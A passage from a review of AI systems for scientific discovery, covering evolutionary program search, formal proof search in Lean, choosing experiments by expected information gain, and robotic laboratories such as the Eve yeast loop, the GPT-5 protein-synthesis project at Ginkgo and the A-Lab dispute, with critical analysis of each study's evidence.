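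Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the space of possible answers matters far more than the search method. This is convincing for the uncertainty inequality, which has so few numbers to choose that any competent search finds the best ones. It is less convincing for the autocorrelation inequalities, where the answer is a step function with any number of steps, because the method and the budget still matter when no search is close to exhausting the space. On the second of these inequalities, the three methods' results ranged from 0.874 to 0.896, and AlphaEvolve later reached 0.961 with 50,000 steps.

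### Contests, and a case for more machinery

The baselines also did well outside mathematics. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per problem, each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Gideoni and colleagues suggest this may be because ShinkaEvolve sometimes edits a file when a complete rewrite would make better use of a limited number of attempts, and because its strictly sequential search can commit too early to a poor approach.

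They also used ten past competitions from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, and gave each method 24 hours. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for such contests, on six of the ten, but independent sampling did so on only two. Programs almost never ran at the first attempt, so both baselines needed an extra step in which the model repaired its code using the error messages. (The study's remaining comparison had very noisy scores, a problem that a later section takes up.)

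Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, argue for adding components to program search. Their open-source system, CodeEvolve, uses islands, evolving prompts and an archive of varied programs. They compared it with a version that had only basic evolution and one that always started from the same program. When packing 32 circles into a square, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's original result. With 26 circles, basic evolution needed more than twice as many tests as the full system to reach the same result. CodeEvolve also found the best answer on six of nine problems when compared with ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. All three systems had the same model and budget, with three runs per problem.

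Those tests used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model. With Gemini 2.5 models, CodeEvolve reached 1.554 and 0.871 on the two autocorrelation inequalities. Independent sampling with Gemini 2.5 had done slightly better on both, with 1.535 and 0.874. The two studies used different budgets and settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that CodeEvolve's advantage depends on the problem and the model.

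### Training the model during the search

In all these systems, the language model stays the same throughout the search, and only its prompts change. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trains the model as well. Its loop produces 512 programs at each step, then uses reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to write programs like the ones that scored well.

They compared runs with and without training, using two small open models and three runs of each kind. On the third autocorrelation inequality, where lower is better, the larger model averaged 1.521 with training and 1.549 without, although the untrained runs produced about 50% more programs. On circle packing, training improved the smaller model's average from 2.10 to 2.35, even though the trained runs produced only a third as many programs. A model trained on circle packing also did better on other problems, so it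 had learned something more general than how to pack circles. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends this idea to 371 optimization tasks.

Two control experiments help explain the gain. When the researchers rewarded the model only for writing its edits in the correct format, training had no benefit. When every attempt started from the original program, training did worse than ordinary search without training. A good final program is so different from the original that the model almost never writes it in one step. The model needs to learn from intermediate programs, which the database supplies.

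The size of that database matters too, but only in long runs. OpenEvolve usually keeps 70 programs. In tests by Wang and colleagues with the smaller model, this worked well for about the first 20,000 programs and then stalled, while runs with a database of 10,000 kept improving. Gideoni and colleagues' ShinkaEvolve runs lasted 500 to 800 rounds, so they may have ended before the mechanisms for preserving variety could help.

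Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed the goal of the training. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a search needs only one excellent answer. Their system, TTT-Discover, instead maximizes

log E[exp(β · R)]

where R is a program's score, E is the average over the model's outputs, and β controls how much extra weight high scores get. Suppose a safe strategy always scores 0.9, while a risky one usually scores 0.5 but reaches 1.0 once in a hundred tries. The averages are 0.9 and 0.505, so ordinary training favors the safe strategy. With β = 100, the formula gives 90 for the safe strategy and about 95.4 for the risky one, so the preference is reversed.

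A run produces 25,600 programs and costs about $500. All three methods in the comparison below use the same open model, gpt-oss-120b. The last column shows the running time of a GPU kernel on Nvidia's H100 chip, in microseconds. Lower values are better throughout.

| Method | Erdős's minimum overlap | First autocorrelation inequality | GPU kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 5,390 |
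| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | Not tested |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 1,161 |
| Best earlier result | 0.380924 | 1.50314 | 1,371 |

Independent sampling alone beat AlphaEvolve's record on the overlap problem, but its best kernel took more than four times as long to run as TTT-Discover's, so a baseline that does well on one kind of problem can do badly on another. The table can't show how much of the difference is due to training, because TTT-Discover also builds on earlier programs and independent sampling doesn't. OpenEvolve does build on them, but its prompts grew so long that the model often ran out of room before finishing its answer. ThetaEvolve's runs with and without training are better evidence of the effect of training.

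Researchers keep testing these systems on the same few problems. All seven tasks in *CURIO* (2026), which also trains a model during the search, appear in the ThetaEvolve or TTT-Discover experiments. People had already worked out good formulations and scores for these tasks, so the results are weaker evidence of how the systems would do on a new problem.

### Searching for formal proofs

Formal proof is harder for evolutionary search because an incomplete proof has no obvious score. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, built a simple and an elaborate system for finding formal proofs. In the simple one, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work separately. Each edits a proof sketch, using Lean's error messages to make the next edit. Lean allows a placeholder for any missing step. If gaps remain at the end of a round,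 the model adds notes on what it has learned and starts another.

The elaborate system adds a shared database of sketches and AlphaProof, a program trained to prove statements in Lean. A cheaper model ranks the sketches by plausibility, clarity and novelty to replace the missing scores. The system turns the rankings into Elo ratings, as in chess, and uses these to choose which sketches to develop.

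The elaborate system solved 9 of 353 open problems from a catalog of Erdős's questions, at a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. The team then tried the simple system on those nine problems, and it solved all of them, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. The test favored the elaborate system because the team chose problems that system had already solved. It also doesn't show whether the simple system could have solved any of the other 344.

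The ratings may be one reason evolution added so little. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the sketches that the rating model had placed at the top for a sample of unsolved problems. Many left the entire difficulty in one unproved step that restated the problem. Others relied on theorems "from the literature" that don't exist. Lean would never accept either kind of sketch as a complete proof.

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) found in *h1* that a better simple loop could also cost less than the elaborate system. Their system, h1, compiles the proof after every edit and lets the model search Lean's mathematical library. When the checker rejects a proof, a model summarizes the progress so far and the work continues. On five of the Erdős problems, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a single attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average of $121 per success, while the elaborate system succeeded 76%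 of the time at $317. The comparison omits a sixth problem, number 125, which the elaborate system solved but h1 did not in sixteen attempts.

A simple loop still needs careful design. AxProverBase, another simple loop, rewrites the whole proof in each round. With the same model and a $20 limit per problem, it solved 18 of 100 university competition problems, while h1 solved 69. h1's results also depended on how often it summarized. It solved 50 of these problems when it summarized after every turn, 72 when it did so every ten turns, and 60 when it did so every 200. *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of conjectures about integer sequences, likewise uses a simple loop with a few tools instead of evolutionary search.

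The choice of model also made a large difference. On 100 formalized research problems with known solutions, h1 solved 66 using Gemini 3.1 Pro with a limit of $25 per problem. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, it needed a limit of less than $9 per problem to solve as many. Moalla and colleagues expect better models to keep reducing the value of elaborate workflows.

Some of the formal statements did not express the intended question. Tsoukalas and colleagues' system first solved problem 125 under one reading of the word "density". The team then changed the statement to the intended meaning, and the system solved that version too. h1 disproved a formal statement of the Poincaré conjecture, which is a proven theorem, because the Lean version left out a condition.

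## Choosing the next experiment when tests are few

Program search tests thousands or millions of candidates, and most of them fail. A chemist who can run only twenty reactions can't search this way. If one proposal in a thousand is good, twenty tests have only about a 2% chance of including a good one (1 − 0.999^20). Evolutionary search also extracts little information from a failure, because it records a low score and tries other candidates. When tests are few, the failures have to be informative too. One way to do this is to keep several rival hypotheses and run the experiment that should best distinguish between them.

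### Expected information gain

In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed rating an experiment by how much it should reduce uncertainty. If hypothesis i has probability p_i, the uncertainty, or *entropy*, in bits is

H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. The *expected information gain* of an experiment x is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that will remain once the result y is known:

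EIG(x) = H(now) − Σ_y P(y | x) · H(after y)

Suppose a reaction slows down sooner than it should. The product may be blocking the catalyst (A), the catalyst may be breaking down (B), or an impurity may be poisoning it (C). If the three are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. One experiment is to add some product at the start and see whether the reaction begins more slowly, which only A predicts. A positive result has a one-in-three chance and would leave no uncertainty. A negative result would leave B and C equally likely, with one bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 2/3 of a bit, so the expected information gain is 0.918 bits.

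| Experiment | Predictions of A, B and C | Uncertainty left, on average | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original reaction | All the same | 1.585 bits | 0 |
| Add product at the start | Only A differs | 0.667 bits | 0.918 bits |
| A test with three possible outcomes | All different | 0 | 1.585 bits |

The experiment with the highest gain isn't always the best value. If the three-outcome test costs $1,000 and a yes/no test for A or for B costs $100, testing for A first and then, if necessary, for B also settles the question, at an average cost of $167. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) adds urgency and consequences to the calculation, since a rare but dangerous possibility may justify a test that offers little information on average.

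### A high score or an informative result

*Bayesian optimization* also works with few tests, but it has a different aim. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the score of each untried experiment, with a margin of uncertainty. A common rule is to run the experiment with the highest value of

predicted score + κ · uncertainty

where κ sets how strongly the search favors unfamiliar conditions. This suits a chemist who wants a high yield and doesn't need to know why it is high.

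The two methods can lead to opposite choices of experiment. If hypotheses A, B and C all predict a 90% yield under certain conditions, Bayesian optimization will tend to select those conditions, even though the result would not help distinguish the hypotheses. It will tend to pass over conditions under which they predict yields of 10%, 40% and 70%, although a single accurate measurement there would be enough to tell them apart.

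### How LLM-AutoSciLab runs the loop

LLM-AutoSciLab, the system Kabra and colleagues built to distinguish between rival mechanisms, applies this idea to hypotheses that language models write during the search. In most of its tasks, a hypothesis is an equation with unknown constants.

A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first writes hypotheses in batches of five. The system discards equations that don't work on the data and groups the rest by form, ignoring the constants. It stops generating hypotheses when a new batch barely changes the entropy of the groups, or after 20 hypotheses. A larger model, GPT-4o-mini, then uses a summary of the groups and the results so far to write a leading hypothesis, several alternatives, and ranges of conditions that seem worth testing.

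The larger model doesn't choose the exact experiment. The system samples conditions from the suggested ranges and scores them by how much the hypotheses' predictions f₁, …, f_K disagree:

Δ(x) = standard deviation of log₁₀ f₁(x), …, log₁₀ f_K(x)

It then runs a small, varied selection of the experiments that score well.

Disagreement is easy to compute but is only a rough substitute for information. Suppose three equally likely hypotheses predict values of 1, 1 and 1,000 in one experiment and 1, 10 and 100 in another. The first experiment has the higher disagreement, 1.41 against 0.82, but it can only separate the third hypothesis from the other two, for a gain of 0.918 bits. An accurate measurement in the second experiment would separate all three.

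The system periodically refits the equations to all the results and to resampled versions of the data, with help from PySR, a conventional program that searches for equations. If the predictions vary a lot between resamplings, the system keeps looking for experiments that distinguish between the hypotheses. Once the predictions are stable, it chooses experiments that make the leading equation more precise. Later prompts include a running summary of which forms have passed, failed or remain uncertain.

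### Results on simulated experiments

Kabra and colleagues used three sets of simulated tasks in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026). The first, NewtonBench, has altered laws from 12 areas of physics, so recalling the textbook versions doesn't help. In its gravity tasks, each experiment sets two masses and a distance and returns the force. The enzyme tasks have seven adjustable conditions, some of which may have no effect. In the gene tasks, the system raises or lowers the activity of genes to work out which ones activate or repress others. The scores below are the percentage of tasks in which a method found the right form of equation or, for the gene tasks, exactly the right network.

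| Tasks | Experiments allowed | LLM-AutoSciLab | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench | 20 | 67.6 | 24.5 (Bayesian optimization, then PySR) |
| Enzyme reactions | 60 | 35.1 | 31.6 (fixed library of mechanisms) |
| Gene networks | 20 | 31.1 | 6.7 (GIES, a causal-inference method) |

On NewtonBench, PySR alone found numerically accurate equations for 75% of tasks but the right law for only 24%, so a good fit was weak evidence of the right mechanism. When Kabra and colleagues removed the step that chooses experiments by disagreement, LLM-AutoSciLab did substantially worse on all three sets. They report that the full system needs two to five times fewer experiments overall than the strongest competitors, but their figures conflict. They write in one passage that the strongest competitors catch up on NewtonBench with about three times as many experiments, and in another that the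 runner-up falls short even with five times as many.

The enzyme comparison matters most here because the fixed-library method also chose experiments by disagreement, but people had written its hypotheses in advance. It solved 78% of the easy tasks, which use textbook mechanisms, while LLM-AutoSciLab solved 56%. On the hard tasks, it solved none and LLM-AutoSciLab solved 43%. These results are weaker evidence for letting a model propose new mechanisms than they appear, because the published averages add up only if the fixed-library method faced 38 tasks, three of them hard, and LLM-AutoSciLab faced 57, 21 of them hard. In that case, the fixed-library method would have solved 12 of its 35 easy and medium tasks, and LLM-AutoSciLab 11 of its 36.

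LLM-AutoSciLab also picks its final answer using a score that a real laboratory can't provide. If an equation from the middle of a run scored clearly better against the true law, the system keeps that equation. The main tests had no measurement noise, failed experiments or differences in cost, so they give little evidence of how the system would do with real reactions.

Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, returned to the enzyme tasks with a system that uses a language model only to propose equations. Numerical methods do the rest. They weight each equation by how well it fits, with a penalty for extra constants, and choose experiments by weighted disagreement, so a wild prediction from an implausible equation counts for little. With budgets of 5 to 25 experiments and the same language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, Murphy's agent predicted new conditions much more accurately overall than LLM-AutoSciLab.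 (The comparison covers the 115 of 171 runs in which a version of LLM-AutoSciLab gave usable results at every budget.)

Two of Murphy's examples compare the systems after 15 experiments, and each system did better in one. For a reaction that depended on an inhibitor and on temperature, Murphy's agent had an error of 0.033. LLM-AutoSciLab had an error of 0.750, with an equation that raised temperature to the power of 25.8. For a reaction that followed an unusual power law, LLM-AutoSciLab had an error of 0.018, compared with 0.115 for Murphy's agent.

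### Can a language model pick the experiment itself?

Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, let language models choose the experiments. Each of 200 simulated reactions followed one of 20 known mechanisms, and the model could run five experiments to identify it. After each experiment, a program reported how well every mechanism fitted the data, so the model only had to choose the next starting concentrations. Twenty equally likely mechanisms carry 4.32 bits of uncertainty, more than four yes/no tests can resolve. Each of these experiments could yield more information than a yes/no test because it measured two concentrations at six times.

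Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 identified more mechanisms than either an evenly spread set of experiments or a form of Bayesian optimization that aimed to reduce uncertainty. The other seven models were no better than the evenly spread set, or worse. An approximate calculation of expected information gain beat every model, but unlike the models, it could simulate each mechanism before choosing an experiment.

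The weaker models usually identified which hypotheses remained plausible but were worse at designing a test from them. In one case, two responses had narrowed the 20 mechanisms to the same four. One proposed starving the reaction of starting material, which should stall one of the four but not two of the others. The other proposed adding product, which had little bearing on that difference. This finding relies on language models as judges, and one of two human experts agreed with them only moderately about the quality of the experiments.

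Telling the models to reason through each step made their written predictions more specific but did not clearly make them more accurate. Training may help more. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, trained a model by rewarding it for information gain in the game Twenty Questions. The model then asked better questions in the game and also did better on a test of medical dialogue.

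### Carrying lessons to the next problem

LLM-AutoSciLab's running summary covers only one problem. *HypoForge* (Qian, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries lessons from one problem to the next as written instructions called skills. One skill covers writing hypotheses, another designing a statistical test, and a third writing the code for that test. A language model revises the hypothesis skill after grading a batch of hypotheses and comparing them with known findings. It revises the two testing skills after running tests on a dataset and comparing the outcomes with the known answers. The system keeps a revision only if the score improves.

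On problems it had not trained on, HypoForge confirmed 66% of the hypotheses known to be true when it used skills it had revised after seeing test outcomes. It confirmed 56% without skills and 61% with skills written by people. Results varied by several points between runs, so the advantage over the human-written skills is uncertain. When HypoForge revised its skills without seeing the outcomes, it confirmed 57%, hardly more than without skills, so seeing the outcomes seems to have made the skills useful.

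However, every hypothesis in this count was true, and a test passed if its result was statistically significant, so skills that led to more false positives would also have raised the score. HypoForge needs problems with known answers to learn from, and it analyzes existing data instead of collecting more.

### Hypotheses that nobody proposed

Expected information gain covers only the hypotheses on the list. Suppose the reaction in the earlier example slows down because the catalyst is clumping together, which nobody thought of. The tests for A and B both come back negative. The system then gives C a probability of 1 and calculates that no uncertainty remains. It could not have chosen an experiment to distinguish C from clumping, because it had no prediction for clumping. Murphy acknowledges the same limit in that system, where the weights add up to 1 across the equations it has, with nothing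 set aside for missing ones.

A system can check whether its best hypothesis fits. In *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, Shah and Kartik (2026) tested this with a small library of models of how the body processes a drug. They simulated three drugs whose behavior no model in the library could represent. Each time, their system first settled on one of the library's models, then withdrew that conclusion in later rounds as the mismatch grew. It correctly kept its conclusion for a fourth drug that the library could represent. A conventional measure of the best model's own uncertainty did not reveal the mismatch, because a wrong model can still produce predictions with low uncertainty. But the check depends on the mismatch threshold. It detected all three cases at 0.20 and 0.25, two at 0.30 and none at 0.35.

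A mismatch shows that something is missing but not what. When Murphy's agent finds one, it gives the language model the current equations' errors and asks for six more equations. In one run this happened after 6 and 15 experiments, and the second batch included an equation that sharply reduced the error. The check can't help if a wrong equation fits well, as PySR's often did on NewtonBench. Experiments chosen to separate the listed hypotheses may also never test the conditions where a missing one would stand out, so it makes sense to run some tests under other conditions. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* also recommends leaving room for lines of inquiry that could expose a mistaken starting point.

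Keeping the list of candidate equations varied helps, but it is hard to tell when it is varied enough. LLM-AutoSciLab stops sampling when new batches no longer change the mix of forms, but this may only mean that the model has run through the kinds of equation it tends to write. Murphy's agent keeps up to 24 equations but cuts the list to six when one clearly leads and fits well, which can remove an equation that later data would have favored. Retraining a model on its own successes carries a similar risk. According to *NOVA* (2026), such feedback can lock a system onto early accepted results and suppress alternatives it could originally have reached.

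### Sparse, delayed and noisy results

Zitnik and colleagues argue that systems in biomedicine will have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy results. Noise reduces the information an experiment is expected to provide. If the test for A gives the wrong answer one time in ten, its expected gain falls from 0.918 to 0.479 bits. Running the test twice raises the expected total to 0.678 bits, so the repeat adds less than half as much as the first run. A different experiment may be a better use of the money.

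For a numerical measurement, Murphy gives an approximate upper limit on the gain, which in bits is

½ · log₂(1 + V/σ²)

where V is the variance of the hypotheses' predictions and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, the measurement can't be expected to yield more than half a bit. Kabra and colleagues saw the effect when they added noise to their simulations. At first it only blurred the constants in the equations, but beyond a certain level LLM-AutoSciLab abruptly stopped finding the right form. In the gene tasks, even moderate noise made it much harder to recover a whole network, although the system could still detect many of the individual links.

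When results are slow to arrive, laboratories often test in batches instead of waiting for each result before choosing the next experiment. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), for example, describes a loop that tests about 1,000 designed DNA sequences per round. A batch needs variety, because the experiments with the highest individual scores may all provide the same information. Batching also loses some of the benefit of adapting each experiment to earlier results. In the earlier example, running the tests for A and B together always costs $200 instead of an average of $167, but it takes one round instead of up to two.

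When experimental results are sparse, a system depends more on its language model's prior knowledge, and it is harder to tell how much the feedback contributed. *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026), a report by the biotechnology company Owkin on its own work, describes agents that received experimental results in rounds while searching for genes behind particular effects. They found 166% to 185% more of these genes than random selection did. But an agent with extensive prior knowledge of genes could have beaten random selection without any results, so measuring the value of the feedback would require comparing these agents with the same agents working without it.

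## Loops that run physical experiments

In a physical loop, people or machines have to carry out the chosen experiments, which involves tasks such as mixing liquids, keeping cells warm and reading instruments. In a *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces current systems to two traditions, robot scientists such as Adam, which tested explicit hypotheses, and laboratories that automated long series of experiments, often to improve a recipe or a material. Recent systems increasingly combine the two.

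### One cycle in a yeast laboratory

Eve, the robot that screened compounds against malaria, now grows yeast at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes the closed loop that Eve is now part of. One hypothesis from the paper, about arginine and caffeine, illustrates a full cycle.

The system started with about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast. A pattern-mining program looked for rules that hold for groups of mutant strains, and a regression linked each rule to the levels of amino acids that earlier researchers had measured in those strains. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, including one that cells with less arginine resist caffeine better. This step did not use a language model. People chose the databases, decided what form a hypothesis could take, and kept only traits that their equipment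 could test.

The link between arginine and caffeine was only a correlation, so the next step was an intervention to test it. The language model GPT-4o wrote several plans, and a second agent picked the best one, which was to add arginine to the growth medium and see whether caffeine then did more harm. Software also chose alanine, an amino acid that the regression had not linked to the trait, as a *negative control*. If alanine had the same effect, the effect would not be specific to arginine. A person reviewed every plan for safety.

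A third agent turned the plan into a structured file that other programs could read. Software compared the file with the original hypothesis, and the agent could rewrite a faulty file up to three times. Other programs then arranged the conditions on a plate of small wells and calculated how much liquid the robot should put in each. People prepared the stock solutions and carried scripts between machines that had no network connection.

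A valid file can still fail at the bench, for instance if a bottle is empty. Google Research's October 2026 post *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* introduced VERID, a framework that also checks the equipment. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reported that VERID maintains a *digital twin*, a constantly updated record of the robot arm's position, the liquid in each well, the reagents and the supply of pipette tips. Before each command goes to the robot, the software checks that the tip won't hit anything, suck up air or enter the wrong container. It also stores video and logs so people can trace faults.

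In the yeast laboratory, one robot filled the plate and Eve grew the cells for 20 hours, measuring how cloudy each well became. People occasionally moved plates between machines. A mass spectrometer then measured the chemicals inside the cells, because adding arginine to the medium doesn't necessarily raise the amount inside them.

To interpret the growth data, the software fitted a formula of the form

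log(growth) = a + b·s + c·d + e·s·d

where s is 1 if the well contains caffeine and 0 if it doesn't, and d is the concentration of arginine. (Another term covers the alanine wells.) If e is zero, arginine and caffeine act independently. Caffeine alone cut growth by 53.4%, and arginine alone cut it by 2.5% per millimole per liter. At 5 millimoles, two independent effects would leave about 41% of normal growth. But the interaction cut growth by a further 19% per millimole, which leaves only about 14%.

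Arginine made caffeine more harmful, as the system had predicted. Alanine did too, but to a lesser extent. At 5 millimoles, its interaction with caffeine cut growth by 32%, compared with about 65% for arginine. Part of the effect may therefore come from adding any amino acid, although Brunnsåker and colleagues consider it specific to arginine.

The last step, forming a new hypothesis from the result, happened only once. After an experiment with glutamate and formic acid, the software looked for chemicals in the cells whose levels predicted growth under formic acid. It then proposed testing aminoadipate, the highest-ranked chemical the laboratory had. The other hypotheses came from the original list, so most of the study was automated testing of predictions without closing the loop.

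### What the nine hypotheses showed

Brunnsåker and colleagues evaluated nine hypotheses, eight with new experiments and one with data they already had. Each hypothesis claims that a supplement raises the level of a substance inside the cell and that this changes the cell's resistance to some stress.

| Supplement and stress | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance | Specific to the supplement | Level in cells rose |
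|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes | Yes |
| Glutamate, spermine | Lower | Lower | Yes | Unclear |
| Glutamate, formic acid | Lower | Higher | No | Unclear |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | Lower | No | Not significantly |
| Lysine, concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher | Yes | Yes |
| Arginine, lithium | Higher | Little change | No | Yes |
| Proline, lactic acid | Higher | Little change | No | Yes |
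| Aminoadipate, formic acid | Higher | Higher | Yes | No, it fell |
| Proline, formic acid | Lower | Little change | No | Unclear |

(The paper's own summary table conflicts with its text on the third and fourth rows, where these entries follow the text.)

Only six experiments had a clear effect, and the system predicted the direction correctly in three of them, which is no better than guessing. Those three predictions also passed the control. Both claims held only for arginine and caffeine. The experiments also revealed interactions that the team believes nobody had described before, including a strong protective effect of lysine, the opposite of what the system had predicted. The experiments are better evidence that the laboratory can detect such effects than that the system can predict them.

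The aminoadipate result needs particular caution. Growth under formic acid rose by 7% per millimole relative to what the separate effects would predict. But both chemicals are highly toxic on their own. If formic acid has already stopped most growth, aminoadipate can reduce it only a little further, which can appear as protection in the formula. Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that such saturation may have affected the result.

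Each hypothesis also had its own plate, with about ten replicates of each condition. Replicates on one plate show how much results vary between wells, but not between days or batches of cells.

The university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), reports that two members of the team expect such systems to assist scientists for now, not replace them. The headline overstates the results, since one round of experiments in one laboratory is fairly weak validation. The system makes later checks easier by storing every hypothesis, plan and result, including failures, in a searchable database. The team used these records to test the last hypothesis in the table without a new experiment, since proline had already served as the control for aminoadipate.

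### Cheaper protein synthesis at Ginkgo Bioworks

The yeast system tested few hypotheses, each in detail. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a large robotic laboratory in Boston, instead tested tens of thousands of recipes for *cell-free protein synthesis*, which makes proteins without living cells. The process combines *lysate*, the contents of broken-open bacteria, with DNA that encodes the protein, chemical building blocks and a source of energy. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had OpenAI's model GPT-5 search for mixtures that make a gram of protein as cheaply as possible. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can estimate the yield from the brightness of a well.

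GPT-5 designed plates of 384 wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures in four wells each, and the remaining wells held known amounts of the protein, along with positive and negative controls. A program rejected designs with unavailable reagents or impossible volumes, so the team had GPT-5 write twice as many designs as were needed. Two of the 480 plates had errors that the program missed. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose. In the other, the mixtures exceeded the intended volume, and the team then added a check for this error.

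The work took six months and had six rounds. People changed the conditions between them:

| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | No earlier results; people adjusted stock solutions to reduce noise |
| 1 | 32 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Some extra reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | Better lysate and DNA template, internet access, data-analysis tools, the best earlier recipe, more detailed results |
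| 4 | 62 | Results from round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | A different way of selecting designs |

The best mixture produced protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 per gram of the best published recipe. The yield rose by 27%, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per liter. OpenAI says the six rounds included more than 36,000 mixtures, but Smith and colleagues count 29,527 in those rounds and 36,000 in the whole project.

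GPT-5's share of this improvement is hard to determine. Costs and yields improved sharply in round 3, when people introduced better lysate, a new DNA template, new tools and the published recipe all at once. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, also cautions against giving AI all the credit. But GPT-5 did contribute useful chemistry. Before seeing the published recipe, it suggested cheaper building blocks that also proved important in that recipe.

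At $422 per gram and 3.04 grams per liter, a liter of the winning mixture costs about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for the earlier recipe. The reagents account for only about $65 of the roughly $390 saved. Most of the rest comes from using less lysate and DNA, and the standard protocol fixed the amounts of both. GPT-5's task was to find reagents that kept the yield high despite the smaller amounts. But the higher yield could also be due partly to better lysate, since the team took the earlier recipe's yield from the published paper. Running that recipe with Ginkgo's own lysate would have separated the two explanations, and giving a conventional search method the same number of plates would have provided a baseline for GPT-5.

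The yield also depended strongly on the container. The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams per liter in 2-milliliter tubes, 0.66 in a 96-well plate and 0.29 in the 384-well plates that GPT-5 used for its search. The team thinks differences in oxygen supply are the likely cause. Of the six best mixtures it reported, the two that were cheapest in tubes had the lowest yields in 384-well plates. The 384-well tests in the loop were therefore a rough guide to the final result, and people had to retest the promising mixtures in tubes by hand.

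Another limit is that the team optimized the recipe for one protein. When it tried one of the top mixtures on twelve others, a standard test clearly showed six and a more sensitive test detected nine.

GPT-5 also proposed explanations for what worked. In the last round, mixtures with spermidine, a cheap additive, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per liter, compared with 0.131 for those without it. GPT-5 chose which mixtures received spermidine, and those may have been better in other ways, so the difference does not establish that spermidine doubles the yield. A controlled test would compare the same mixture with and without it. Smith and colleagues describe GPT-5's explanations as plausible but in need of further experiments.

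### Hits that failed once controls were added

A control can overturn a result that looks good by itself. Google used VERID to search for molecules that bind to myoglobin, a protein found in muscle. 张 reports that the system at first seemed to have found better molecules, but added controls showed that they did not recognize myoglobin at all. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round gave better results.

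Controls matter here because a binding test usually measures more than binding to the target. If a molecule gives a signal of 100 in a well with myoglobin and 95 in an otherwise identical well without it, most of the signal comes from something else, such as the molecule sticking to the plastic. A loop without the second well would treat the molecule as a success and design more like it.

In a similar case from the yeast experiments, glutamate improved growth under formic acid by 9.5% per millimole, or about 150% at 10 millimoles. The protection wasn't specific to glutamate. Alanine, the negative control, improved growth by 486% at the same concentration and almost canceled the effect of the acid. Without that control, the result would have looked like a substantial discovery about glutamate.

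The myoglobin case is weaker evidence about the loop as a whole, because the newspaper report doesn't give the controls or how much the next round improved. Google also says its agents found molecules that bind tightly to cancer-related proteins, at concentrations of a few billionths of a mole per liter. The company describes the system as a research prototype, and people still review the molecules' sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robots.

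### The A-Lab dispute

Controls can't help if the laboratory misidentifies what it has made. Misidentification was the central issue in a dispute over the A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory run. Its robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and scan the products with x-rays. In November 2023, its researchers reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new inorganic materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the x-ray data identified them.

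X-rays reflect strongly from a crystal at angles θ that satisfy

2d · sin θ = nλ

where d is the distance between layers of atoms, λ is the wavelength and n is a whole number. The positions of the peaks reveal the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms are where. Software identifies a powder by finding a structure, or a mixture of several, that would produce the observed pattern.

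Two materials can have nearly the same X-ray diffraction pattern. If a predicted compound has two metals in alternating positions, scattering them randomly over those positions hardly changes the distances between atoms. Only a few weak peaks may distinguish the ordered material from the disordered one, and noise or impurities can hide them. The ordered compound might be new even if chemists have known the disordered one for decades. Critics, including the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, argued that in many cases the A-Lab had mistaken known disordered materials for new ordered ones.

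The A-Lab team responded with a correction about two years after the original paper. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain in *Author Correction* that they had used "novel" to mean new to their prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They revised the text and changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials". They also reanalyzed the x-ray patterns by hand and concluded that the platform had correctly identified 36 of its 40 reported successes. They removed the other four from the count because the x-ray data alone were inconclusive. They also dropped one compound from the discussion because the training data had included it by mistake.

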